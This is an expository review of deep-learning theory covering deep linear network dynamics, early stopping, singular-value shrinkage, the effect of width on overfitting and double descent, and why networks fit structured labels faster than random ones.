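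*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) studies deep linear networks whose random initial weights have ordinary size instead of being close to zero. The networks have one output and random, non-white training inputs, and the analysis takes width, input dimension and number of examples to infinity together. The test error has a part due to limited data, a part due to limited width, and a part that would remain after averaging over many networks and training sets. The width part comes from the random initial weights, which a narrow network averages over less well. Under one common way of scaling weights and learning rates with width, wider networks do better throughout training on fresh examples, but under another they can train more slowly. So width-independence is a property of linear networks that start near zero, not of linear networks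 in general.

### What the simulations found

Lampinen and Ganguli tested the theory on students of the size used in the running example, with one or three hidden layers of 50 units. They compared training-aligned starts with random starts at several signal-to-noise ratios.

The aligned students followed the predicted training and test errors very closely, as expected, because the only remaining approximation comes from the size of the matrices. With a rank-one teacher, the test error fell once, stayed low for a while if the signal was strong, and then rose. With three modes, it fell in several steps before it rose.

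Students with random starts learned later than aligned students, especially with three hidden layers, because they first had to align with the data. Their lowest test error was almost identical to that of the aligned students at both depths. The theory therefore predicts the lowest test error better than it predicts when to stop, which limits its use for computing the stopping time in advance. In practice one would watch the error on held-out data anyway.

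A further set of runs, with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a rank-one teacher, varied the rank of the student. The lowest error hardly changed. The random students lagged more as their rank fell, because a low-rank student starts with less of its weight along the direction it has to learn. These results directly support the width claim, but only for linear networks with a rank-one teacher.

Depth helps a little in the aligned case. For the example with s̄ = 3, solving the four-layer equation gives a best stopping time of about 4.9τ, and the strongest noise mode reaches half its final strength at about 9.1τ. At the best stopping time, that mode has reached only 0.005, compared with about 0.15 with two layers, so it adds almost nothing to the lowest test error of 0.158. This comparison assumes an overall starting strength of 0.001 at both depths.

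### The number of training examples

Let D be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. So far D has been 1. Lampinen and Ganguli extend the theory to other values of D for networks whose layers all have the same width. For these networks A = 1, the noise band at D = 1 runs from 0 to 2, and the detection threshold is 1.

When there are D times as many examples as inputs, with D greater than 1, the teacher's contribution to the input-output correlation matrix grows in proportion to D, while the noise grows only as √D. The theory for D = 1 therefore still applies, with every signal-to-noise ratio multiplied by √D and learning D times faster. A teacher mode of strength 0.5 is hidden by the noise at D = 1 and emerges only when D exceeds 4.

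With fewer examples than inputs, the training inputs span only some of the input directions, and the student's response to the others stays at its small starting value. Within the spanned part, the signal is multiplied by √D, and D replaces A in the formulas for inflation and overlap. A mode then emerges only if s̄⁴ is greater than 1/D. However strong the signal, the test error is also at least 1 − D, because a randomly chosen teacher direction has only a fraction D of its squared length within the spanned part and the student learns nothing about the rest. The formula in the paper's appendix can give a test error below this limit, apparently because its overlap lacks a further factor of √D.

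The lowest test error reached during training always falls as examples are added, but the error at the end of training does not always fall. For s̄ = 3 and 100 units in every layer, a student trained to the end has a test error of about 6.1 with 50 examples, 11.1 with 100 and 5.6 with 200. With few examples, the student picks up no noise in the directions the data don't cover, and with many, the noise averages out. The error is highest in between, when there are just enough examples to cover every direction and the student fits all the noise. Advani and Saxe had already described the protective effect of uncovered directions in networks with one output. Bordelon and Pehlevan find a similar peak in test error in deeper linear networks with random initial weights when training goes on too long.

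Real inputs are not exactly perpendicular. When Lampinen and Ganguli trained on Gaussian random vectors of about unit length instead, the lowest test error was slightly higher than with perpendicular inputs but followed it closely.

### When the inputs are not white

With white inputs, a teacher mode that is clearly stronger than the noise stays that way however long training continues. The test error rises because the network also learns noise modes. Gaussian inputs still have the same variance in every direction on average. Data that vary much more in some directions than in others are a harder case, and the network may lose even the teacher's mode as training continues.

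Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, analysed a single weight matrix that learns a teacher of rank one. In their main example, half the input directions are ten times larger than the other half. Training is a hundred times faster along the large directions, and the matrix soon learns the teacher from them. Along the small directions, fitting the noise in the outputs takes larger weights, so the noise in the weights is ten times bigger there, but it arrives late. They conjecture, with numerical evidence, that a weak teacher never appears, a strong one appears and stays, and one of intermediate strength is visible only until the late noise hides it. They found the same behaviour in simulations with a smooth spread of input variances.

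Early stopping therefore helps more on such data than the white-input theory suggests. It works here even without depth, but it would not work if the teacher lay along the slow directions.

Two-layer networks combine the two effects. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, studied a two-layer network whose inputs have unusually large variance in one direction. The correlation between input and output governs the first phase of learning, and the other main directions of the data govern the second. The final test error is lower when the high-variance direction lines up better with the task. This work has not produced an equally simple rule for the best stopping time.

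### Shrinking the singular values directly

Early stopping is limited when the teacher has several modes, because each mode has its own best strength s̄O but a single stopping time fixes all the strengths at once. Suppose the teacher has modes of strength 6 and 2, with the same 100 inputs and 50 outputs. Their best strengths in the student are 5.88 and 1.63. By the time the student has learned enough of the weaker mode, the stronger one has overshot to 6.12, and the student has also fitted some noise. The lowest test error with early stopping is about 0.080, compared with 0.070 if each strength were set to its own best value.

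Lampinen and Ganguli therefore propose a method without gradient descent:

1. Compute the SVD of the input-output correlation matrix and keep the modes above the noise band.
2. Invert the inflation formula to estimate s̄ from each ŝ.
3. Compute O from s̄, give the mode the strength s̄O, and set all other modes to zero.

In the model, this method never does worse than gradient descent stopped at the best time. With a single strong teacher mode, the two give nearly the same error. In simulations, the lowest error that trained students reached matched the method's prediction.

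Statisticians already knew the method as singular-value shrinkage, a way to clean up noisy matrices. Gavish and Donoho (2014), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values*, derive the best strength for squared error as the true strength times the two cosines, which is s̄O, and then write it directly in terms of the data:

s = √((ŝ² − 1 − A)² − 4A) / ŝ for ŝ above 1 + √A, and zero otherwise.

For ŝ = 3.25 this again gives 2.75, without first estimating s̄. They also credit an equivalent estimator, in a more complicated form, to Shabalin and Nobel's *Reconstruction of a Low-rank Matrix in the Presence of Gaussian Noise* (2010).

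Shabalin and Nobel explain why it is enough to adjust the strengths and leave the slightly wrong directions alone. If nothing is known in advance about the directions of the true matrix, and the noise favours no direction, then for any method of estimating the true matrix, some method that keeps the data's singular vectors and changes only the singular values does at least as well on average. Lampinen and Ganguli's randomly chosen teachers satisfy this condition. Gavish and Donoho add that, for large matrices, their formula does as well as any method that changes only the singular values. The 0.158 in the running example is therefore a lower bound on the error of every learning method, neural or not. An early-stopped student of any width comes close to it, so width can make little difference.

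The statistical work also gives a way to judge early stopping. A student that stops at a given time has almost fully learned the modes above a certain strength and has learned almost nothing of those below it. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) similarly notes that stopping gradient descent on a product of matrices early gives a low-rank approximation whose rank depends on the stopping time. This resembles hard thresholding, which keeps the data modes above a cut-off unchanged and deletes the rest. For square matrices, in units where the noise band ends at 2, Gavish and Donoho give the worst-case squared error per true mode as 2 for optimal shrinkage, 3 for hard thresholding with the best cut-off, and 6 for soft thresholding, which subtracts the same amount from every singular value. Hard thresholding does worst on modes of intermediate strength, just above the noise, and soft thresholding does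 worst on strong ones. Early stopping does somewhat better than a hard cut-off when training can stop while a mode is still growing, as it can with a single teacher mode.

The shrinkage formulas above assume that the noise level is known and equal to 1. Shabalin and Nobel estimate it from the singular values inside the noise band, and Nadakuditi (2013), in *OptShrink*, computes the best strengths from the data for a wider class of noise. Shrinkage also needs a matrix that contains everything the network can learn. For a deep linear network on white inputs, this is the input-output correlation matrix. A network with activation functions has no such matrix, so there are no singular values to shrink, and gradient descent with early stopping remains the available approximation.

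## Width and overfitting in nonlinear networks

In the linear model, width hardly changes the lowest test error as long as the student is wide enough for the teacher's modes, starts from small weights and has a strong signal to learn. This need not hold for a nonlinear network, which has no fixed list of modes and can compute more functions as it gets wider.

### Overfitting starts earlier with an activation function

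Lampinen and Ganguli repeated their linear simulations with the same teachers and student sizes, but with a leaky ReLU after each hidden layer. This activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. The error again fell in stages, stayed flat for a while if the signal was strong, and then rose. But the rise began earlier than in linear networks, especially with three hidden layers. Every student had the same width, so these runs support the linear account of how error changes during training but don't test the claim about width.

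Lampinen and Ganguli suggest that noise modes "stow away" on strong modes that the network has already learned. In a linear network with separated modes, a weak noise mode grows from its small starting value at its own slow rate. In a nonlinear network, it could instead use the large weights of a signal mode. They call this explanation likely but report no experiment that isolates it.

A short calculation shows that noise can enter a nonlinear network quickly, though it leaves open how much of the earlier overfitting this explains. The calculation looks at a hidden unit at the start of training, when the network's output is still close to zero, and assumes that the unit's output weights point along the output direction of the strongest data mode. In a linear network, the gradient then pushes the unit's input weights exactly along that mode's input direction, v. With a plain ReLU, only the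 examples that switch the unit on contribute to the gradient. If the unit responds to v, these are the examples with a positive component along v. When the training inputs are perpendicular to each other, as in the linear model, the combined push from these examples has two parts of about equal size, one along v and one perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is sampling noise, because it depends on which inputs happen to be in the training set and would average to zero over many new random inputs. It nevertheless enters the weights at the speed of the strongest mode. For a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by c, the perpendicular part is (1 − c)/(1 + c) times as large as the part along v.

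### Double descent and early stopping

In many of the best-known experiments on width, which use networks trained to the end, test error falls as the network grows, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. The threshold is the size at which the network can just fit all its training examples, and researchers call the pattern double descent. In the linear model, final test error rises with width and then levels off, with no second fall. In nonlinear networks, extra units beyond the threshold give training more ways to fit the same examples. A common explanation of the second fall is that gradient descent then finds smoother fits than a network at the threshold can produce.

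Image classifiers show the peak in test error most clearly when some training labels are wrong. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained residual networks (ResNets, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers) on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. The interpolation threshold was at a base width of 18, and the test error peaked slightly earlier when the training images were randomly shifted and flipped. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) varied the width of an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with 0%, 10% and 20% of labels wrong, and found double descent at all three levels.

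*On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) recounts 2019 experiments in which Nakkiran and colleagues found that double descent was most prominent with added label noise and less pronounced with early stopping. They also found that some medium-sized networks did worse when trained on more data for a fixed, large number of passes, but they could not reproduce this effect at any network size with early stopping. Similarly, the linear model's final test error peaks at an intermediate number of examples, and early stopping removes this peak.

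Test error can also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) studied this with up to 10% label noise, averaging ten runs for each combination of width and noise. The effect was slight or absent at a width of 32, and it did not appear at any width below 2.5% noise. It was strong at widths of 64 and 92 with 10% noise, but there the first fall reached a lower error than the second, so stopping early gave better results than training to convergence. The paper also found conditions in which stopping early was worse.

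These experiments are consistent with the linear model's prediction that width matters much more at the end of training than at the best stopping time. They don't show that the best error is independent of width, because a "less pronounced" peak may still be present. The linear model also does not allow for a second fall in error that goes below the first.

### Whether wider networks overfit sooner

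In the linear model, the best stopping time for a strong signal hardly depends on width, but in nonlinear networks it can. *On Optimal Early Stopping* (2022) trained ResNets with widths from 10 to 60 on CIFAR-10 and found that the best stopping time came earlier as width increased, at both 10% and 30% label noise. Adding layers to a ResNet of width 20 had the same effect at 20% noise.

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, reach the opposite conclusion for networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. Their target is a nonlinear function of the input's projection onto one direction, plus noise. If the output weights start small, the network learns the direction in a time that does not depend on its width m, and test and training error stay close during this time. Overfitting starts only after a time proportional to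 m.

Wide networks overfit later because fitting noise requires large weights. The network's output is an average over its m hidden units, and a known bound on what such a network can fit implies that it cannot reproduce pure noise unless its output weights are, on average, at least about √m in size. Gradient flow takes a long time to produce weights that large, whereas learning the target only needs weights of ordinary size. Montanari and Urbani prove that the gap between test and training error grows no faster than about t²/√m, where t is training time, which rules out early overfitting in wide networks. The longer delay, proportional to m, is predicted by an approximate theory that replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions. The theory matched simulations of real networks with 200 inputs well.

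The two results are compatible because they make different comparisons. Montanari and Urbani keep the number of examples divided by the number of weights fixed, at 0.3 in their main example. With 200 inputs, a network of width 100 then gets 6,000 examples and one of width 1,000 gets 60,000. In the ResNet experiments, the wider networks had the same training set as the narrower ones. A wider network can therefore overfit later when its training set grows with it and sooner when the training set stays the same. The linear model's claim is about a fixed training set, so the ResNet result is the more direct test of it. That result shows that the time to stop training depends on width, unlike in the linear model, but it doesn't address the error at that time.

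In the linear model with white inputs, overfitting adds noise, but the student keeps the teacher modes it has learned. Montanari and Urbani find that their nonlinear networks also lose part of the signal when training continues too long. The hidden units turn away from the true direction while the output weights grow, until almost none of the learned direction is left. The test error then approaches that of a method with fixed features.

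The learning rate can complicate comparisons between widths. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on 500 simulated examples and averaged the results over five datasets. Below a width of 500, the test error was nearly the same at every learning rate. Above it, large learning rates gave noticeably different test errors. In an experiment that trains all widths at one learning rate, an effect of the learning rate may therefore look like an effect of width.

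### How closely networks of different widths agree

A network that never sees the same example twice cannot overfit, so training on a stream of fresh examples shows the other effects of width. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) trained networks of several architectures this way. Early in training, wide networks of different widths had the same loss curves and made the same predictions on individual test examples. On CIFAR-5m, a much larger dataset of images similar to those in CIFAR-10, networks of realistic width continued to agree throughout training.

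On two harder tasks, language modelling and classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with many classes, the differences between widths grew during training. The paper traces them to two causes. The first is variance in the outputs due to the networks' random starting weights. This variance is inversely proportional to width, and averaging the outputs of several networks removes it. The second, which the paper calls the bias of narrower width, remains after averaging, so an average of several narrow networks still did worse than one wide network.

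*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) studies how test error changes with width, measured as the number of units in the last hidden layer, in networks trained on a fixed set of images. Above a width of 350, the networks fitted all their training examples, and the gap between their test error and that of an average of 20 of the widest networks shrank roughly as one over the square root of the width. In a 40-layer image network, a randomly chosen part of the last hidden layer did about as well as a complete network of that smaller width. The thesis concludes that added units first learn new features and then become near-copies of existing ones, whose random errors average out.

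When a deep linear network starts from near-zero weights, those weights add almost no randomness to the final map. Ordinary networks start from larger weights, so some of their dependence on width comes from the initialisation and would also appear in a linear network with similarly large starting weights.

### Width and the speed of learning

The linear networks of Bordelon and Pehlevan are the clearest example of width affecting test error without limiting what a network can compute. They have a single output, so one hidden unit per layer is enough to represent any linear target. But the part of their test error that comes from the random starting weights contains a factor inversely proportional to the number of hidden units per input.

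How width affects training speed depends on the parameterisation, the rule for how the starting weights and updates change with width. In mean-field parameterisation, the change in the hidden features does not depend on width, and wider networks learn faster. In neural tangent parameterisation, this change shrinks as one over the square root of the width, so a very wide network enters the lazy regime and can train more slowly. The best learning rate stays about the same across widths in mean-field parameterisation and increases with width in neural tangent parameterisation.

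With small starting weights, the effect of width on training speed depends on the architecture. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) compared linear networks with linear self-attention in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. A self-attention layer, the main component of language models, consists of units called heads, which let each element of a sequence draw information from the others. The linear version omits the normalising step. The training data had three components with strengths in the ratio 1 to ½ to ⅓. Adding hidden units had little effect on the linear network's loss curves, but adding heads clearly shortened the plateaus in the attention layer's curves.

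The difference comes from the way small weights grow. In a two-layer linear network, all hidden units grow along the strongest data direction at the same exponential rate, which depends only on the data, so adding units does not change the plateaus.

In an attention head, the output contains a product of three sets of weights, so the growth rate of one weight depends on the product of two others. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², where v is the size of a head's weights. Its solution, v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t), diverges at time 1/v(0). A head that starts at 0.010 diverges at time 100, and one that starts at 0.008 diverges at time 125. When the first has reached a size of 1, the second is still at 0.04, so the loss has a plateau before the second head learns. If the second head had started at 0.0095, it would have diverged at about time 105, and the plateau would have been shorter.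 Random starting values lie closer together when there are more of them, so adding heads shortens the plateaus.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham also confirmed that when all the data's components were made equally strong, the linear network lost every plateau except the initial one, while the attention layer's plateaus only became shorter. These results make it unsafe to apply the linear model's timing to attention, but they concern training loss and do not directly measure the attention layer's lowest test error.

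Width can also help a network find a function that a narrow network could represent. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) studies the sparse parity problem, in which every input is +1 or −1 and the output is the product of k of them. A network given the right k inputs needs only a number of hidden units proportional to k. Finding those inputs is much harder, because no single input is correlated with the output and the gradient contains only a weak signal of the right combination.

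The analysis uses effective width, the number of independent directions in the hidden units' activity, so near-copies of a unit don't count. For a learner that sees noisy gradients, the number of fresh examples times the effective width must be about d^(k−1), up to constants and logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs. Doubling the effective width halves the number of examples needed. But once the effective width exceeds the number of examples, the output weights alone may fit the training set before the hidden units have learned the right inputs, and something else must keep those weights small to prevent overfitting.

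The linear model has only a weak version of this search. A narrow student with random starting weights is slower to align with the teacher's mode, but the input-output correlation matrix contains that mode from the start, whereas for a parity function the matrix contains only noise.

### Width relative to the number of examples

Bayesian theory gives the most exact results on finite width. It replaces training with an average over the predictions of all possible weight settings, in which settings that fit the examples better count more. Because there is no training time, these results concern what the data and architecture allow, and don't cover early stopping.

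If the width goes to infinity while the number of examples stays fixed, the usual scaling of the weights turns the average prediction into that of a kernel method, which predicts the output for a new input from a fixed measure of its similarity to the training inputs. The hidden features do not adapt to the task. Li and Sompolinsky (2021) analysed deep linear networks in which width and number of examples grow in proportion. As Bordelon and Pehlevan recount, the result is again a kernel, but the training data rescale it. Pacelli and colleagues (2023) and Baglioni and colleagues (2024) then argued from theory and experiments that the same rescaling describes feature learning in nonlinear Bayesian networks. Cui and colleagues (2023) found that the learning curves of linear networks also describe nonlinear ones when the student has the same form as the teacher and all sizes grow in proportion.

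This strongly supports the linear theory, but with a limitation. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) points out that when the number of examples is only proportional to the input dimension, the best possible prediction reduces to linear regression. A wide nonlinear teacher then looks linear because there are too few examples to reveal its nonlinearity. Its nonlinear features become learnable only when there are many more examples than input dimensions.

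In *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, Hanin and Jiang (2026) show that LP/N acts as an effective depth for networks with L hidden layers of width N and P training examples. A network with 5 hidden layers of width 10,000 and 1,000 examples has an effective depth of 0.5, and one with 20 layers and the same width and number of examples has an effective depth of 2. When LP/N is close to zero, the network behaves as if it were infinitely wide, and its kernel does not depend on the data. To first order in LP/N, the network is still equivalent to a kernel method, but the kernel depends on the training data. Whether a larger LP/N makes the data more probable under the model depends on the task, and the paper gives a criterion for when it does.

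In this theory, the effect of width depends on the number of layers and examples. Doubling the width has the same effect as halving the number of layers, and it changes the effective depth as much as halving the number of examples would. The theory assumes that there are fewer examples than input dimensions, and that the activation function becomes closer to linear as the network grows. Each layer is then only slightly nonlinear, though the nonlinearity accumulates over many layers. Networks in common use are less linear than this, so the resemblance to linear networks is partly a result of the theory's assumptions.

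### Why larger models still do better

The linear model predicts that width stops mattering only when the student is at least as wide as the teacher's rank. This can be consistent with scaling laws, which describe how the test error of large models often falls as a power of their size, the number of training examples and the computation spent on training. If a task has a long tail of weaker and weaker components, every practical network may be too narrow to represent all of them, and a wider one will do better at any stopping time.

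The linear model can show this directly. Take as many outputs as inputs, and let D again be the number of examples divided by the number of inputs. With the best shrinkage of singular values, a teacher mode of strength s̄ that stands clear of the noise costs a squared error of 2/D − 1/(D²s̄²), and a mode that the student leaves out costs s̄². Suppose that the teacher has 30 modes with strengths 10.2, 5.1, 3.4 and so on, the j-th being 10.2/j. The formulas then give these test errors:

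| Student width | D = 1 | D = 4 | D = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.9% | 10.7% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 13.6% | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| 30 | 13.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% |

With one example per input, only ten modes are detectable above the noise, and making the student wider than ten gains nothing. With four times as many examples, twenty modes are detectable, and widening the student from ten to twenty helps. At D = 16 every mode is detectable and the widest student does best. Width and data therefore have to grow together, as they do in the training of large models. An early-stopped student would do somewhat worse than the table shows, because all the modes would share one stopping time.

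Nguyen and Barbier find the same pattern in a nonlinear network. Their teacher has one hidden layer of k units, which they treat as features, and the i-th unit's output weight is proportional to i^(−β). Using methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous but agree with simulations, they derive that a feature is learnable only if its signal-to-noise ratio exceeds a threshold set by the activation function. Features cross this threshold one at a time as examples are added. Each learned feature contributes an error proportional to 1/D, and each unlearned feature contributes its squared output weight. The number of learnable features, which they call the effective width, grows as D^(1/(2β)). For β = 1, this is the square root of D, as in the linear example.

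They also used Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, to train students with 10 to 100 hidden units on data from a teacher with 200 inputs, 100 tanh units and β = 1. Below the effective width, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the student's width. A student with 10 units has to leave out features that hold 5.2% of the teacher's total squared output weight, against 2.4% for 20 units and 0.6% for 50. Here width limits what the network can represent, which produces a scaling law in model size.

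The error rose again once students were wider than the effective width. With 40,000 examples, a student narrower than the teacher did better than one with all 100 units. The extra width caused overfitting, because the wider student used its extra units to fit features that could not be learned from the data. In the linear model, early stopping removes most of this extra error. Nguyen and Barbier trained their students for 10,000 passes through the data, and their comparison does not show whether the full-width student would have matched the narrower one if training had stopped earlier.

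## Why structured data are learned faster than random data

Networks can fit both structured and random data, but they usually take longer to fit random data. Lampinen and Ganguli's theory suggests why. A low-rank teacher produces training data with a few strong modes. Replacing the outputs with random numbers of the same size spreads that strength over many weak modes, which a deep linear network learns slowly.

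### Training on random labels

In some experiments, Zhang and colleagues randomised all or some of the labels. In others, they kept the labels but reordered the images' pixels or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. Their networks still fitted the CIFAR-10 training set with unchanged training settings. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 classes.

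Zhang and colleagues report that random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly. Training took longer as the share of corrupted labels grew. The networks began to fit noise images sooner than real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images lie farther apart than photographs of the same class, which makes it easier to attach arbitrary labels.

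Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, studied how the delay changes with network and dataset size. They counted the epochs (passes through the training set) that a network needed to reach 100% training accuracy, with and without some of the input images replaced by Gaussian noise. Using fewer hidden units or more examples slowed training on all the datasets, but much more on those containing noise. Their explanation is that a new photograph partly repeats patterns the network has already learned, whereas a new noise image has to be learned from scratch.

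They also trained a network on MNIST for a single epoch from 100 different random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With noise images, the misclassification rates differed between examples no more than chance would produce. So in the first epoch the network was already using patterns shared between real examples.

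### A few strong modes against many weak ones

Lampinen and Ganguli made a random version of their task by keeping the perpendicular inputs and replacing the outputs with independent Gaussian numbers of the same variance. The inputs then carry no information about the outputs, so the input-output correlation matrix contains only noise. Its singular values fill a band with the same shape as the noise band, but wider because of the extra variance.

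Take the running example of 100 inputs, 50 outputs and one teacher mode of strength 3. The squared entries of the structured matrix add up to about 59, of which 9 come from the teacher and 50 from the noise. The random matrix has the same total. In units where the noise alone has variance 1, its variance is

σ² = s̄²/50 + 1 = 1.18,

and its singular values run from σ(1 − √A) to σ(1 + √A), or from 0.32 to 1.85. The variance formula printed in Lampinen and Ganguli's paper divides the noise term by the number of inputs but does not do the same to the signal term, so it mixes two scalings. It would put the top of the band at 0.74, well below the 1.71 that the noise alone produces.

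In the structured data, the strongest mode has strength 3.25 and holds 18% of the total squared strength. In the random data, the strongest mode has strength 1.85 and holds 6%. With ε = 0.001, the learning curve reaches half height at 1.24τ for the first and 2.03τ for the second. The whole training error, computed from the same formulas, develops as follows:

| Time t/τ | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
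| Structured data | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Randomised data | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

The network learns the structured data faster at first, but by 3τ it has caught up on the randomised data. Once it has learned the teacher's mode, the rest of the structured data is also noise, slightly weaker than the noise in the randomised set. Lampinen and Ganguli therefore claim only that training error starts falling later on random data, as their simulations show.

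The delay is much longer if the structured data are clean. Without noise in the outputs, the teacher's mode reaches half height at 1.33τ, and the network then has nothing left to learn. Randomising those outputs spreads the mode's squared strength of 9 over 50 modes with strengths between 0.12 and 0.72. The strongest reaches half height at 4.5τ and the weakest at 19τ. With the usual noise, a teacher mode of strength 1 gives a data mode of strength 1.73, while the strongest mode after randomisation has strength 1.72, so there is practically no delay. In the linear model, the length of the delay therefore depends on the strength of the signal.

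### A single layer shows no gap

On white inputs, a single layer learns every mode at the same relative speed. If it starts from zero, its error follows

training error = e^(−2t/τ).

The error does not depend on Ŵ. At t = τ it is 0.135 for both structured and random outputs. In the linear account with white inputs, the difference in learning speed therefore comes from depth.

If the inputs are not white, a single layer learns fastest along the high-variance input directions. It therefore fits structured outputs that depend mainly on those directions sooner than random outputs, which depend on all directions about equally. The main alternative to Lampinen and Ganguli's explanation extends this idea to nonlinear networks.

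### The kernel explanation

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and trained only its first layer of weights. Such a network is in the lazy regime and behaves like a kernel method. The Gram matrix H lists the kernel's measure of similarity for every pair of training examples. For inputs x and x′ of length one, the entry is

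x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′)) / 2π.

Let y be the list of training labels, u the list of the network's outputs after k steps, and η the learning rate. Arora and colleagues proved that, up to a small error,

‖y − u‖² = Σ (1 − ηλ)^(2k) (v·y)²,

where the sum runs over the eigenvectors v of H and their eigenvalues λ. Each eigenvector is a pattern of labels across the training set, and the network learns that pattern at a speed set by its eigenvalue. Suppose there are only two patterns, with ηλ equal to 0.1 and 0.001. After 50 steps, labels that follow the first pattern have a squared error of less than 0.01% of its initial value. Labels split evenly between the two still have 45% of theirs.

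To test this, the researchers computed H for two classes of MNIST and two classes of CIFAR images. The eigenvalues fell off quickly. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster than the random ones, and was slowest on labels constructed to follow the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, as the theorem predicts.

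The same matrix gives a bound on test error. For n training examples, its main term is √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n), which does not depend on the network's width and is large when the labels lie along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. As Arora and colleagues randomised more of the labels, the bound rose along with the measured test error. The kernel account thus explains both fast training and good generalisation, as the linear model does, but for a nonlinear network on real images. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) gives a similar explanation, based on the derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its weights.

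However, the theorem applies to networks very different from those used in practice. It requires a width that grows as the seventh power of the number of examples, so a thousand examples would need at least 10²¹ hidden units, up to constants. Practical networks are far narrower, and their features usually change during training.

### Where the two explanations disagree

The kernel account and deep linear networks differ most clearly when the inputs are perpendicular and have length one, the case that Lampinen and Ganguli studied. Different inputs then have zero similarity, so H is half the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues are equal. The kernel account therefore predicts that structured and random outputs train at the same speed. Its bound on test error is 2 for any labels of +1 and −1, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. On the same inputs, a deep linear network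 with small initial weights learns structured outputs sooner than random ones.

With a single output, the input-output correlation matrix has one row and therefore one mode. If the inputs are white, the strength of this mode is the Euclidean length of the label vector. Randomising the labels without changing their variance doesn't affect this strength, so the linear model predicts no gap in learning speed. The kernel account, by contrast, predicts a gap when similar inputs tend to have the same label. Arora and colleagues' two-class tasks need only one output and show a gap, but they don't rule out the linear account, because real images are far from white and a linear network would also learn fastest along their high-variance directions.

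Larger outputs speed up learning in the deep linear network but not in the kernel formula. Doubling every output doubles the singular values of the data, which in the running example cuts the half-height time of the strongest mode from 1.24τ to 0.68τ. In the kernel formula, doubling the labels doubles the remaining error at every step, so the relative speed stays the same.

These differences are expected between the rich and lazy regimes. Even in the linear networks of Dominé and colleagues, the gap on white inputs disappears if the imbalance between the layers is large enough. Which explanation applies to a nonlinear network therefore depends on how far its features move. The kernel account also makes a prediction about Zhang and colleagues' noise images, which the white-input linear model does not. Independent noise images are much less alike than photographs, so their Gram matrix should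 have fewer very small eigenvalues, and arbitrary labels should be easier to fit.

### What networks do with wrong labels

Training a single network on a mixture of right and wrong labels shows the order in which it learns signal and noise. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that a deep linear network memorises noisy modes late. Early in training, the network therefore gives roughly the teacher's answer even to training examples whose recorded outputs are noisy.

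Nonlinear classifiers often behave similarly. When Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images, test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the training set. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tracked the mislabelled examples in fully connected networks. At epoch 5, the networks predicted the true class for 96% of these examples when a fifth of the labels were wrong, and for 83% when four fifths were. They had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23, while test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6.

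Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found the same order in small language models trained from scratch to add four-digit numbers. They gave 5% of the 40,000 training sums a wrong answer. By step 4,000, the model produced the correct first digit for nearly all of these sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, it began to produce the wrong answers instead. Even then, decoding the second-to-last layer gave the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about a tenth. In the last layer, the memorised digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

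### Tasks where noise comes first

Structured data are not always learned faster than random data. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular addition (finding the remainder when a sum is divided by 113) with some of the labels corrupted. Early in training, the networks fitted the wrong labels faster than the right ones. This happened in both small and large networks and with several optimisers.

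Liu and Lu trace this to full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set. The wrong labels are a small group, and at the start the combined gradient pushes harder towards each of them than towards each right label. With small batches, the push towards particular wrong labels changes from one update to the next, and the effect weakens or vanishes.

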